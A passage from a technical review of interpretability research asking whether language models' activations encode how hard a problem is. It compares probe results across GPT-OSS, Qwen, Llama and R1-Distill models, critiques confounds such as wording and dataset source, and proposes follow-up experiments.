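GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on AMC by majority vote was 60.3 percent at low effort, 77.8 percent at medium and 83.7 percent at high. Using these figures for $p$ gives ceilings of 0.85, 0.72 and 0.64. If the probe tracked the underlying order equally well at every setting, a correlation of 0.58 at low effort would drop to 0.49 at medium and 0.44 at high, close to the reported 0.50 and 0.40. This is an extreme case because the model surely solves some problems on only some attempts, which would make the drop smaller. Still, the correlation could fall substantially without any change in what the activations encode.

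Ties of this kind do not affect an AUROC on yes-or-no outcomes, so they cannot explain the decline on AMC from 0.793 to 0.691. The AUROC probably fell because the probe had fewer failures to learn from. If accuracy on the training problems matched the overall figures, the 640 training problems included about 254 failures at low effort and about 104 at high effort. MATH, with 6,000 training problems, still had about 480 failures at high effort. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark where extra effort raised the success rate only from 77 to 79 percent, the AUROC fell only from 0.71 to 0.69.

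*Stop Before You Fail* (2025) reports the same problem with other reasoning models. Linear classifiers trained on activations at the last prompt token could separate the questions a model solved from those it did not, but less accurately within one benchmark than across several pooled benchmarks. GSM8K contained too few unsolved questions for the classifiers to learn the difference reliably.

In Lugoloobi's data, GSM8K fits this explanation poorly. The number of failures fell in about the same proportion as on MATH, yet the AUROC dropped by 0.09. Some of that drop may be chance, since only 74 failures were left in the test set. A direct test would be to refit the low-effort AMC probe with only 104 failures in its training set and check whether its AUROC also drops to about 0.69.

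The small number of attempts per problem explains less. If true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, sampling noise would limit the correlation to about 0.98 with 50 attempts and 0.85 with 5. That could explain the gap between the Qwen models' 0.64 and GPT-OSS-20B's 0.58 at low effort. But the team used five attempts at every effort level, so the number of attempts cannot by itself cause a decline between levels.

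Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that the signal may survive at high effort in a form that a linear probe cannot detect. Their evidence is that a small neural network with one hidden layer raised the average AUROC at high effort from 0.64 to 0.76. All of this improvement comes from AIME 2025, which had only two failures and where the network scored 0.858 and the linear probe 0.375. The network did worse than the linear probe on the other two test sets, MATH (0.823 against 0.855) and GSM8K (0.610 against 0.680).

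The network also did badly on AMC success rates, with a correlation of 0.11 at high effort. It was probably overfitting, since it has hundreds of thousands of weights and was trained on 640 problems, so the low correlation doesn't show that the signal has disappeared. Even on human difficulty at low effort, where the signal is plainly linear, the network scored 0.77 against the linear probe's 0.84. The results give little support to a hidden non-linear signal, but the network predicted too poorly to rule one out.

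A last possibility is that the longer a model thinks, the more its success depends on what happens during the thinking. This explanation requires problems to differ in ways that only become visible once the model starts working on them, such as whether the obvious approach leads to a dead end. Chance alone is not enough, because a probe can still predict how often attempts succeed even if random sampling decides whether each one does.

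Predictions made partway through a response provide some evidence for this. *Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal, Chechik and colleagues, 2025) predicted whether Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B would succeed on three mathematics datasets, using equal numbers of successes and failures so that a shortage of failures could not affect the results. For Llama, accuracy before the first token was between 60 and 76.4 percent. By the end of the response, it rose from 60 to 69.4 percent on algebra questions but slipped from 76.4 to 75.9 percent on Olympiad problems. The models always output the most probable next token, so the prompt fully determined each response. Where the prediction improved, the later activations must have made explicit something that the probe could not read from the prompt. Both are conventional models, and their responses were limited to 512 tokens, so the effect could be larger in long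 thinking blocks.

*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) predicts whether the next intermediate answer in the thinking of a reasoning model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, will be correct. Prediction accuracy peaked at 79 percent at the end of the stretch of reasoning that led to the answer. It was 14 points lower a tenth of the way through and 10 points lower halfway through. Much of what determines whether an answer is correct therefore becomes readable only late in that stretch. But this would be true at any effort level, and neither experiment compares levels. On the current evidence, the scarcity of failures is the better explanation for the decline on AMC, though the thinking itself may also contribute.

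### Difficulty as rated by GPT-4o

Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, tried to find the components that produce the difficulty signal. They fitted a linear probe to the final-layer activation at the last prompt token, using DeepMath problems with difficulty levels from 3 to 9. The correlation between predicted and labelled difficulty was 0.85 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 0.87 for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 0.82 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

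A language model produced these labels, although Lee's team describes them as human annotations. In *DeepMath-103K*, He, Liang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rate each problem six times according to guidelines from Art of Problem Solving and averaged the ratings. The probe therefore predicts how difficult GPT-4o judges a problem to be from reading it, not how well humans or models perform on it. The ratings do have some connection to performance, since several models are less accurate on problems rated as harder.

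The probes' correlations also shrink when Lee and colleagues control for prompt length, topic and the model's uncertainty about its first output token, to 0.10 for Qwen, 0.43 for the R1-Distill model and 0.29 for Llama. On MATH500, whose difficulty levels come from a different source, the same probes reached 0.47, 0.25 and 0.41 without retraining. The probes capture some general information about difficulty, but far less than the original scores imply.

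To locate the signal, the team looked at attention heads, the parts of a transformer layer that bring in information from other tokens. Each layer has several heads, and their combined output goes into the residual stream. The team kept one head at a time in the final layer, set the others to zero, and measured how far the remaining output pointed along the probe's direction. They subtracted the average for level-3 problems from the average for level-9 problems. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, heads 7, 8, 16 and 23 pushed the output towards "hard" on the difficult problems, while heads 10 to 13 showed the opposite pattern. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the pattern for heads 10 to 13 was reversed, and Llama had no clear pattern.

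Difficulty is also confounded with source. He et al. kept only problems rated 5 or higher from their main sources, chiefly the question-and-answer site Math StackExchange, and took easier ones from the existing SimpleRL dataset. A head that separates level 3 from level 9 may therefore be responding to the style of the source.

Lee and colleagues then altered the heads while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ran. To raise the predicted difficulty, they doubled the output of the "hard" heads and cut the output of the "easy" heads to a tenth. To lower it, they did the reverse. The average prediction for level-3 problems rose from 2.7 to 3.8 or fell to 1.6, and the average for level-9 problems rose from 9.6 to 10.2 or fell to 7.1. This test is nearly circular, because they had selected these heads for their effect on the same probe.

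A fairer test uses a new probe, fitted to separate data, and compares the selected heads with random heads and with heads of similar activation size. The table gives the resulting shifts in predicted difficulty.

| Intended change | Heads altered | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Selected | −0.135 | −0.653 | −0.273 |
| Lower | Similar size | −0.158 | +0.537 | −0.056 |
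| Lower | Random | −0.370 | −0.073 | +0.010 |
| Raise | Selected | −0.045 | +0.379 | +0.003 |
| Raise | Similar size | +0.064 | +0.833 | −0.030 |
| Raise | Random | −0.139 | +0.039 | −0.082 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the control heads had much weaker effects or effects in the wrong direction. This holds for lowering the predicted difficulty in the R1-Distill model and Llama. But in Qwen, where the team first identified the heads, random heads lowered the prediction almost three times as much as the selected ones, and the attempt to raise the prediction lowered it slightly.

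The effects on response length are also inconsistent. Amplifying the "hard" heads made Qwen write 14.5 percent fewer tokens on level-3 problems and 4.2 percent fewer on level-5 problems, which the team interprets as giving up early on problems that seem hard. But amplifying the "easy" heads also shortened Qwen's responses, by 108 tokens on average. Raising the difficulty made Llama write 267 more tokens, even though the new probe's prediction for Llama had hardly changed. Since length changed without a matching change in predicted difficulty, the altered heads probably affect length in some other way.

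## Whether reasoning training creates the encoding

Reasoning training could create an internal estimate of difficulty, or it could train a model to use an estimate it already had. One way to check is to fit the same kind of probe to a reasoning model and to the model it was trained from. Probes predict how difficult mathematics problems are for humans almost equally well in both models.

### Base models and their descendants

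A base model has been trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions or reason at length. Many of the 60 models that Lugoloobi and Russell probed are base models, and the full results also cover later versions of them. The table gives each version's best correlation with human difficulty. The instruct versions have had ordinary chat training. The reasoning versions are R1-Distill models or, for Qwen3, the models that offer both thinking and non-thinking modes.

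| Base model | AMC: base | AMC: instruct | AMC: reasoning | Codeforces: base | Codeforces: instruct | Codeforces: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.860 | 0.864 | 0.871 | 0.624 | 0.757 | 0.718 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.868 | 0.874 | 0.884 | 0.649 | 0.811 | 0.798 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.824 | 0.832 | 0.833 | 0.541 | 0.575 | 0.629 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.841 | 0.849 | 0.851 | 0.630 | 0.616 | 0.705 |
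| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.855 | 0.850 | 0.846 | 0.592 | 0.720 | 0.718 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.833 | – | 0.837 | 0.524 | – | 0.623 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.868 | – | 0.871 | 0.585 | – | 0.695 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.834 | – | 0.852 | 0.543 | – | 0.720 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 0.857 | – | 0.857 | 0.578 | – | 0.692 |

Nearly all of these are true parents and children. The exception is the distilled 70B model, which DeepSeek built on the later Llama-3.3.

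On AMC, the correlation is on average only 0.007 higher for the reasoning versions than for the base models, and the largest gain is 0.018. With 500 problems, a correlation near 0.87 has a standard error of about 0.01, so most of these differences could be chance. How difficult a math problem is for humans can therefore be read from a model before reasoning training, and even before chat training.

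On Codeforces, the reasoning versions score about 0.11 higher than the base models, but ordinary chat training has almost the same effect. In the five families with all three versions, the average is 0.61 for base models, 0.70 for instruct models and 0.71 for reasoning models. The chat template may explain much of this gain. Lugoloobi and Russell wrapped every prompt in a template, which base models have had little or no training on, and the Codeforces prompts also put formatting rules after the problem. A base model may represent the difficulty of a programming problem while processing it but carry less of that information forward to the final tokens, where the probes are applied. Fitting probes to the last token of the problem would test this.

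Some base models have also seen a lot of reasoning before "reasoning training" begins. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, studied Olmo-3-7B, whose training data is public. The data for mid-training, a late stage of base training, includes synthetic reasoning traces, and 83 percent of these open with "Okay". When the team forced the base model to begin its response with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay", its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 42 to 78 percent. A version of the same base model trained with reinforcement learning scored 75 percent. A similar opening raised Qwen3-14B's base model from 72 to 87 percent, so the Qwen3 rows may not compare models with and without exposure to long reasoning. The Llama-3.1 rows are a better test because Meta released those models before o1 appeared, and their base versions already score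 0.860 and 0.868.

### Probes during reinforcement learning

Lugoloobi and Russell also tracked the encoding during training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 8,890 MATH problems at level 3 or above, using GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). This reinforcement learning method samples several answers to each problem, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. They saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model) after every step and fitted new probes to each one. The model's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 64.7 percent to a peak of 76.2 percent at step 43 of 67.

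The probes for human difficulty on AMC held steady or improved, particularly in the middle layers. The GSM8K probes, whose labels come from other language models' results, got worse across the early and middle layers, losing up to half their score in some layers.

Lugoloobi and Russell interpret the GSM8K labels as a noisy signal that GRPO overwrites, and argue that difficulty estimates derived from models become misaligned as the model improves. *Efficient RLVR Scheduling via Graph-Structured Online Difficulty Estimation* (2026) does report that a model's own success rates, measured once before GRPO, quickly stop describing the model in training. But the GSM8K labels were never specific to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, so its improvement did not make them less accurate. The choice of training problems might matter more. GRPO trained the model only on problems much harder than those in GSM8K, and the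 model may have lost distinctions among easy problems that did not help it during training.

The team then tested whether checkpoints with better probe scores also perform better. Because both change during training, the team fitted a straight line to each against the training step and compared the residuals. For AMC, checkpoints with better probe scores than the trend also tended to have better MATH500 accuracy than the trend (slope +6.66, p < 0.001). For GSM8K, the relationship was negative (slope −0.63, p = 0.022).

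These p-values are hard to trust. They come from a single training run of one model, and neighbouring checkpoints aren't independent observations because they are nearly the same model. Subtracting a straight line also doesn't fully remove the trend when progress is uneven. If accuracy and the AMC probe score both rise quickly and then level off, both will lie below their straight lines at the start and end of training and above them in the middle, which produces a positive slope even if they have nothing else in common. A GSM8K score that falls quickly and then levels off would produce a negative slope in the same way. Comparing the changes from one checkpoint to the next, over several runs, would be more convincing.

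This experiment also differs from the training of a model like R1. The evaluation limited responses to 3,000 tokens, and the results do not show whether the link between difficulty and length became stronger. The steady AMC scores show that difficulty remained readable, but the team fitted new probes at every checkpoint, so the direction that encodes it could have changed.

### Paths during thinking

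Gjølbye and colleagues compared six reasoning models (four R1-Distill models, QwQ-32B and Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning) with similar instruction-tuned models. Each model attempted 500 problems each from Codeforces, MATH and SATBench, a set of logic puzzles about whether a list of conditions can all be true at once. The team measured difficulty on its Rasch scale for language models.

In code, ridge probes on the last prompt token did about as well on reasoning models as on instruct models. The gaps were close to zero and favoured the reasoning model in some pairs and the instruct model in others. This extends the AMC result to a difficulty scale based on models' results, using pairs in which both models were trained on chat.

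However, the comparison could have missed an improvement in predicting the part of difficulty that goes with longer thinking, which is the part most relevant here. The paper's appendix describes removing the linear effect of response length from both the activations and the difficulty scores before fitting probes. If this step included the prompt probes, they could predict only the part of difficulty unrelated to length.

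The models differed much more once they started writing. At a given layer, the activations at successive tokens form a path through activation space. Gjølbye's team recorded a point every ten tokens during the thinking block, or during the text before the answer for models without one, and measured how direct the path was:

$$D = \frac{\lVert h_T - h_0 \rVert}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - h_{t-1} \rVert}.$$

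Directness is the straight-line distance from the first point to the last, divided by the total distance travelled. A straight path has a directness of 1.

Directness depends heavily on the number of steps. If each step had length 1 and a random direction, a path of $T$ steps would cover a total distance of $T$ but typically end only about $\sqrt{T}$ from where it began, giving

$$D \approx \frac{\sqrt{T}}{T} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

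If activations moved at random, directness would be about 0.10 after 100 steps and 0.05 after 400. Real activations don't move at random, but their longer paths are also less direct. Since models write more on harder problems, their paths would be less direct there even if difficulty affected only length. In the raw code data, the median correlation between difficulty and directness was −0.73 for reasoning models.

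To correct for this, the team predicted directness from the logarithm of response length, with a separate regression for each model and layer. They then correlated difficulty with the part of directness that length did not predict.

| Problems | Reasoning models, median corrected correlation | Instruct models, median corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Codeforces | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| MATH | +0.05 | −0.11 |
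| SATBench | +0.26 | +0.24 |

On harder coding problems, reasoning models follow a straighter path than their response length would predict, while instruct models show no such pattern. The correlation between difficulty and straightness is already present in the first tenth of the thinking block and hardly changes afterwards. The difference between reasoning and instruct models is small in mathematics and almost absent on the logic puzzles.

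The code result depends somewhat on the correction method. The reasoning models kept their advantage under all four methods the team tried, but its size varied. Comparing problems in bins of similar length, instead of fitting a curve, partly reversed the ranking of the models by corrected correlation (a rank agreement of −0.62 with the main method). A second measure, of how much the path's curvature varies, had a median correlation with difficulty of about −0.5 in reasoning models under the main correction, but only −0.02 under the least favourable one. The two groups also produce different kinds of text. An instruct model may write only a short explanation before its code, while a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens of trial and error.

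*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) finds a related difference by dividing the activations during the chain of thought into a small number of recurring states. Reasoning models move between these states in more distinct patterns than base models do. Both studies find that training mainly affects what happens after the prompt.

### Learning to use an existing encoding

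Given these results, it is plausible that base models already encode difficulty and that reasoning training teaches them to use the encoding to adjust how long they think. The paths offer little direct support for this, because Gjølbye's team found no effect on them when it altered the difficulty direction. Response length offers better evidence. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks on the prompt activations of four base models and their chat versions. The networks could predict response length and the number of reasoning steps for both, but were clearly better at it for the chat versions. Fine-tuning therefore seems to strengthen the link between prompt and length. However, these models were fine-tuned for chat, not reasoning, and the base models' responses may simply be more erratic, which would make their length harder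 to predict.

In at least one case, reasoning training gave a new role to a direction that the base model already had. Reasoning models often backtrack, meaning they drop a line of reasoning and try another. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran reasoning traces through the base model Llama-3.1-8B and computed a mean-difference vector from its activations shortly before each backtrack. Adding this vector to the reasoning model R1-Distill-Llama-8B made it backtrack more. Adding it to the base model did not, nor did adding a similar vector taken from the reasoning model.

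Reuse may not fully explain the encoding in distilled models. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to reproduce reasoning models by steering their base models at selected tokens. This recovered about 76 percent of the accuracy gap for models trained purely with reinforcement learning, but only about 11 percent for models trained on another model's reasoning. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches when to use existing abilities, while distillation adds new ones. The reuse hypothesis is least secure for the models Sheng and colleagues used for their length probes, which were R1-Distill models and QwQ-32B. Steering recovered only about 20 percent of the gap for QwQ-32B.

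Training can also make other information easier to decode from a model's activations. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* reports that probes predicting whether an answer is correct work much better on R1-Distill-Llama-8B than on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This is consistent with the stable difficulty scores, because those were measured at the end of the prompt, while the correctness probes use activations from during the response.

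A researcher could repeat Ward's experiment with difficulty in place of backtracking, computing a difficulty direction from Llama-3.1-8B's prompt activations and adding it, at the prompt tokens only, to both the base model and R1-Distill-Llama-8B. If the hypothesis is right, the direction will lengthen the reasoning model's thinking much more than the base model's responses, and random vectors of the same size will not. If this effect appeared only with a direction taken from the reasoning model, training would probably have created a new encoding.

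A simpler test, which needs no steering, is to fit one probe to the base model's prompt activations and another to the reasoning model's, and have both predict the reasoning model's thinking length. Similar accuracy would mean that the information needed for the prediction was available before reasoning training, but it would not show that the reasoning model uses it.

The base model has no thinking block, so its response lengths are hard to compare with the trained model's, but the forced openings used by Wang, Dravid and colleagues offer a way around this. Forcing the Olmo base model to begin with "Okay" increased its average response from about 4,800 to 6,700 tokens. They also found that reinforcement learning changed the model's next-token probabilities mainly at the first two positions, where it made the useful opening much more likely. Training may therefore have taught the model to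 start deliberating more often, while the link between difficulty and the length of that deliberation already existed. If so, the base model's responses after a forced "Okay" should grow with difficulty about as steeply as the trained model's.

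## How much of the signal is wording and task format

A probe could predict difficulty well from a model's activations even if the model doesn't estimate difficulty, because hard and easy benchmark problems use different words. Olympiad problems mention circumcentres and polynomials, while grade-school problems mention apples and dollars. Wording can also reveal which contest a problem comes from. AIME answers must be whole numbers up to 999, so many AIME problems define a fraction $m/n$ with "relatively prime" $m$ and $n$ and ask for $m + n$. A probe could use this phrase to predict that a problem is probably harder than a typical AMC question. Prompt length, the amount of notation and the answer format can give similar hints, and prompt activations may encode all of these.

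### Word counts and prompt length

Lugoloobi and colleagues compared their probes with two predictors that use only the text. One uses the number of words in the prompt. The other uses TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which counts the words in each problem and gives rare words more weight. A common version scores word $w$ in problem $d$ as

$$\text{count}(w, d) \times \ln\frac{N}{n_w},$$

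where $N$ is the number of problems and $n_w$ is the number that contain the word. Among 640 problems, a word found in half of them has a weight of 0.69 and a word found in five has a weight of 4.85. A linear regression then learns how much each word adds to or subtracts from the predicted difficulty.

On the AMC problems, TF-IDF reaches a correlation of 0.72 to 0.74 with human difficulty, compared with 0.83 to 0.87 for activations and 0.15 for prompt length. TF-IDF therefore achieves much of the probe's score, even though it ignores word order and cannot tell "twice as many boys as girls" from "twice as many girls as boys". Correlations with the models' own success rates are 0.25 to 0.47 for TF-IDF and 0.19 to 0.30 for prompt length.

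The activations still add something. Let $r_a$ be the correlation for activations and $r_w$ the correlation for words. A prediction that combines the two must explain at least $r_a^2$ of the variance in the ranking, so the activations account for at least

$$\frac{r_a^2 - r_w^2}{1 - r_w^2}$$

of the variance that the words leave unexplained.

| Model | TF-IDF, human difficulty | Minimum share of the rest explained by activations | TF-IDF, success rate | Minimum share of the rest explained by activations |
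|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.72 | 42 percent | 0.47 | 24 percent |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.72 | 50 percent | 0.47 | 24 percent |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 0.74 | 35 percent | 0.42 | 19 percent |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 0.74 | 31 percent | 0.31 | 17 percent |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 0.74 | 31 percent | 0.25 | 10 percent |

The fourth column also suggests why success is harder to predict at high effort. TF-IDF uses only the problems' words, which are the same at every effort level, yet its correlation falls from 0.42 to 0.25, a steeper proportional drop than the probe's. A change in the activations can't explain that drop, so at least part of the decline probably comes from the success labels.

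The activations have a smaller advantage on programming problems. On LiveCodeBench, Lugoloobi and colleagues predicted whether at least one of five attempts would succeed. The probe's AUROC was 0.91 for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and 0.90 for the 7B version, against 0.86 and 0.84 for TF-IDF. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, TF-IDF slightly beat the probe (0.83 against 0.81). LiveCodeBench collects problems from several contest sites, and word counts may simply identify the site. TF-IDF also beat the probe on AIME 2025 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B (0.84 against 0.77), but that model solved only three of the 30 problems.

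Simple measures of the prompt's size and make-up explain much less of the variance in difficulty than its vocabulary does. Gjølbye and colleagues fitted a ridge regression using the number of characters, words, sentences and numerals, and the share of distinct tokens. These five measures explained about 4 percent of the variance for code and 8 percent for mathematics.

### What the remaining gap means

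The gap between activations and TF-IDF shows that activations contain more information about difficulty than this regression can extract from word counts, but the extra information may still come from wording. The regression must learn each word's weight from the few training problems that contain it, and it cannot use words it has never seen. A language model has already learned that "orthocentre" and "circumcentre" are related, so a probe can apply what it learned from one to the other. Lugoloobi's team also removed stop words, which are very common words. Stop-word lists usually include "how", "many" and "least", which often mark a counting or optimisation problem in mathematics.

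MATH and GSM8K supplied thousands of training problems, but TF-IDF still trailed the activations by 0.06 to 0.08 in AUROC on MATH and by 0.05 to 0.22 on GSM8K. A shortage of training problems therefore can't fully explain the gap.

*Structured but Silent* (2026) used stronger text baselines, but it studied which capabilities a request calls for rather than how difficult it is. On ordinary requests, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B was right 94 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for word counts and 84 percent for sentence embeddings from a separate model. On 220 requests with misleading surface cues, the probe's accuracy fell to 60 percent and the baselines' to 39 and 37 percent. The probe seems to have relied heavily on surface cues while also using information that the text baselines missed. Difficulty probes may well do the same.

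For factual questions, probes on hidden states can be barely better than the question's wording at predicting whether the model will answer correctly. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared probes with baselines that included the question's category, which is a rough guide to difficulty. Hidden states improved the prediction of correct answers by only 2.4 points, less than the variation between cross-validation folds. They improved the prediction of whether the model would refuse or make something up by 7.4 points over TF-IDF, so generally weak probes don't explain the small gain for correctness.

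### Topic

The probes of Lee and colleagues lost much of their correlation with difficulty when the team controlled for topic, prompt length and first-token uncertainty. If $r$ is the original correlation and $r'$ the controlled one, the three controls must together explain at least

$$\frac{r^2 - r'^2}{1 - r'^2}$$

of the variance in the difficulty ranking. This comes to 71 percent for Qwen, 69 percent for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 64 percent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. First-token uncertainty on its own explains 36, 15 and 3 percent, and prompt length never explains more than 6 percent. Topic probably accounts for most of the rest. Either GPT-4o's ratings depend heavily on a problem's topic, or the team used such narrow topics that the control fitted individual problems.

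Topic doesn't explain everything the probes learned. When Lee and colleagues applied the probes to MATH500 without retraining, the probes ranked problems about as well within each of the seven subjects as across the whole set. The average correlation within subjects was 0.49 for Qwen, 0.22 for the R1-Distill model and 0.43 for Llama, each within 0.03 of that model's correlation across the whole set.

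### The task-format study

A probe can also succeed by recognising which dataset a question comes from. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, using probes that classify the type of reasoning a question requires. They ran Qwen3-14B in non-thinking mode on 250 questions from each of three datasets: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction (applying rules), ARC-Challenge for induction (generalising from examples) and αNLI for abduction (choosing the best explanation). A linear probe on the last prompt token identified the reasoning type with 100 percent accuracy at layer 32 of 40. But each type came from a single dataset, so a probe that recognised only the dataset would have scored just as well.

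The team then predicted each activation from the dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response, and subtracted that prediction. A new probe trained on the remainder was right about 33.5 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that format accounts for the entire separation.

The control almost guaranteed this result. Each reasoning type corresponds to one dataset, so subtracting what the dataset predicts moves the average activations of all three types to nearly the same point. A linear probe would then fail even if the model represented reasoning type perfectly. The team concedes that the control may remove genuine signal. A less drastic check used only LogiQA and ARC, which both have four answer options, and the probe still separated them almost perfectly. The probe therefore didn't need a difference in the number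 of options, but it could have used vocabulary, subject matter or reasoning type. The study shows that this common design cannot separate reasoning from format, which is a weaker conclusion than its title suggests.

Difficulty probes are less vulnerable because difficulty varies within a dataset. Subtracting each dataset's average activation would preserve the differences between its easy and hard problems. But if a collection takes its easy and hard problems from different sources, a probe could still score well by recognising the source. DeepMath does this, as does the AMC collection to some extent, since it pools several contests. Recognising the source may also explain why the probes in *Stop Before You Fail* did better across pooled benchmarks than within one. Computing the correlation separately for each AMC contest would show how much of the probe's score doesn't depend on differences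 between contests.

### Transfer to new datasets and question types

A probe that depends on one dataset's wording should do badly on another dataset. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes to predict success on MATH and on GSM8K, then tested each on both datasets. The table gives the AUROC, with TF-IDF trained and tested on GSM8K for comparison.

| Model | GSM8K probe on GSM8K | MATH probe on GSM8K | TF-IDF on GSM8K | MATH probe on MATH | GSM8K probe on MATH |
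|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.758 | 0.730 | 0.582 | 0.841 | 0.760 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.767 | 0.720 | 0.568 | 0.846 | 0.794 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.640 | 0.515 | – | 0.739 | 0.589 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 0.761 | 0.710 | 0.670 | 0.845 | 0.662 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 0.629 | 0.725 | 0.580 | 0.850 | 0.540 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 0.686 | 0.692 | 0.627 | 0.860 | 0.656 |

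In all five rows with a TF-IDF score, a probe trained without any GSM8K problems predicted success on GSM8K better than word counts fitted to that dataset. This is the paper's strongest evidence that the probes use more than a dataset's vocabulary.

R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is the exception, as its difficulty signal seems unusually tied to the training data. Its MATH probe did little better than chance on GSM8K. Its DeepMath probe had the highest correlation of Lee's three on DeepMath but was the weakest on MATH500. This is also a reason for caution about the length probes, which Sheng and colleagues fitted mostly to R1-Distill models.

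*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that success probes transfer reasonably well to new datasets in the same domain, especially in mathematics, but not consistently between domains, such as from factual questions to mathematics. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test transfer from mathematics to code.

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) gave each planning question two difficulty scores based on language models' results, then trained probes on seven types of question and tested them on the eighth. With Qwen3.5-27B, the probes' mean squared error was 2.72, compared with 3.81 for a predictor that used a few simple features, such as the number of actions and the length of the plan. A predictor given only the question type had an error of 4.00, but this is a weak baseline because the test type was always absent from the training data.

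When the team removed everything in the 27B model's activations that the simple features could linearly predict, the error rose to 3.60, which erased about two thirds of the improvement over 4.00. For the 9B model, the error rose only from 3.29 to 3.37, so the larger model's advantage depended on information that overlaps with the simple features. Some of that information may reflect real difficulty, since a longer plan can make a problem harder.

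Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, predicted whether small models would write a correct conclusion to logic problems. Before the answer began, four simple features, including the number of premises and the prompt length, predicted this better than any hidden-state probe on new logical structures.

### Pairs with matched wording

Comparing two attempts at the same question holds both wording and difficulty fixed. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) did this with a probe on the first 48 tokens of the reasoning, which scored the correct attempt above the incorrect one 74 percent of the time. This method can't test prompt activations, because they are the same for both attempts. Testing them requires prompts that differ in difficulty but not in wording.

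Villuri and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B a set of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed. Some false conclusions used the same words as the true one but swapped the roles of two things. The model always answered yes, but a probe on its activations at that answer separated true conclusions from these rearranged ones with an AUROC of 0.897. For the 4B and 8B models, they probed the last prompt token instead and reached 0.989 across all kinds of false conclusion. Prompt activations can therefore contain properties of a problem that can't be identified from its vocabulary.

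The same approach could test difficulty with the prompt "Find the prime factors of $N$". The table shows what a probe should predict under three hypotheses.

| $N$ | Prime factors | Probe reads only words | Probe reads the size of the number | Probe reads difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | 7 × 13 | Same for all | Easy | Easy |
| 282,429,536,481 | 3 multiplied by itself, 24 threes in all | Same for all | Hard | Fairly easy |
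| 136,117,223,861 | 104,729 × 1,299,709 | Same for all | Hard | Hard |

Comparing the first and last rows would show whether the probe responds to anything besides the words, but not whether it responds to difficulty or just to the length of the number. The last two rows separate these because both numbers have 12 digits and end in 1, but differ in how hard it is to find a factor. Someone trying primes in order would find a factor of the second number at the second prime and of the third number only at the 10,000th. A probe for thinking length might still rate the second number well above 91, because dividing by 3 repeatedly takes many steps.

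A researcher would need to test hundreds of numbers and several kinds of problem, because with only one pair, the model might remember a famous power of 3. If an AMC probe gave the last two numbers the same score, the activations might still contain the information, since training on contest problems may not have fitted the probe to use it. Fitting a new probe to factoring prompts alone would test whether they do. If every number had 12 digits, word count and prompt length wouldn't help the new probe, so any success on unseen numbers would have to come from the numbers themselves.

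## What thinking length actually follows

Prompt activations carry information about a problem's wording, topic and difficulty, but a model need not use all of it when it thinks. Researchers can test what affects thinking length by changing one property of a problem or prompt at a time and counting tokens. The number of steps a solution requires has a strong effect, and so do some prompt changes that leave the problem unchanged, such as putting Shakespeare's plays before it.

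### Steps and states

Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025), in *Critical Thinking*, separate two kinds of complexity with the help of finite automata. A deterministic finite automaton is an abstract machine that has a fixed set of states and reads a string one symbol at a time. Its current state and the next symbol determine the state it moves to. To work out whether 00110 contains an even or odd number of ones, an automaton needs two states. It starts in "even", switches at every 1 and stays put at every 0:

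$$\text{even} \xrightarrow{0} \text{even} \xrightarrow{0} \text{even} \xrightarrow{1} \text{odd} \xrightarrow{1} \text{even} \xrightarrow{0} \text{even}$$

The run length $N$ is 5 because the machine reads five symbols, and the number of states $k$ is 2. A ten-digit string doubles the run length without adding a state. Asking for the remainder after dividing the number of ones by 3 adds a third state but leaves the run length at 5.

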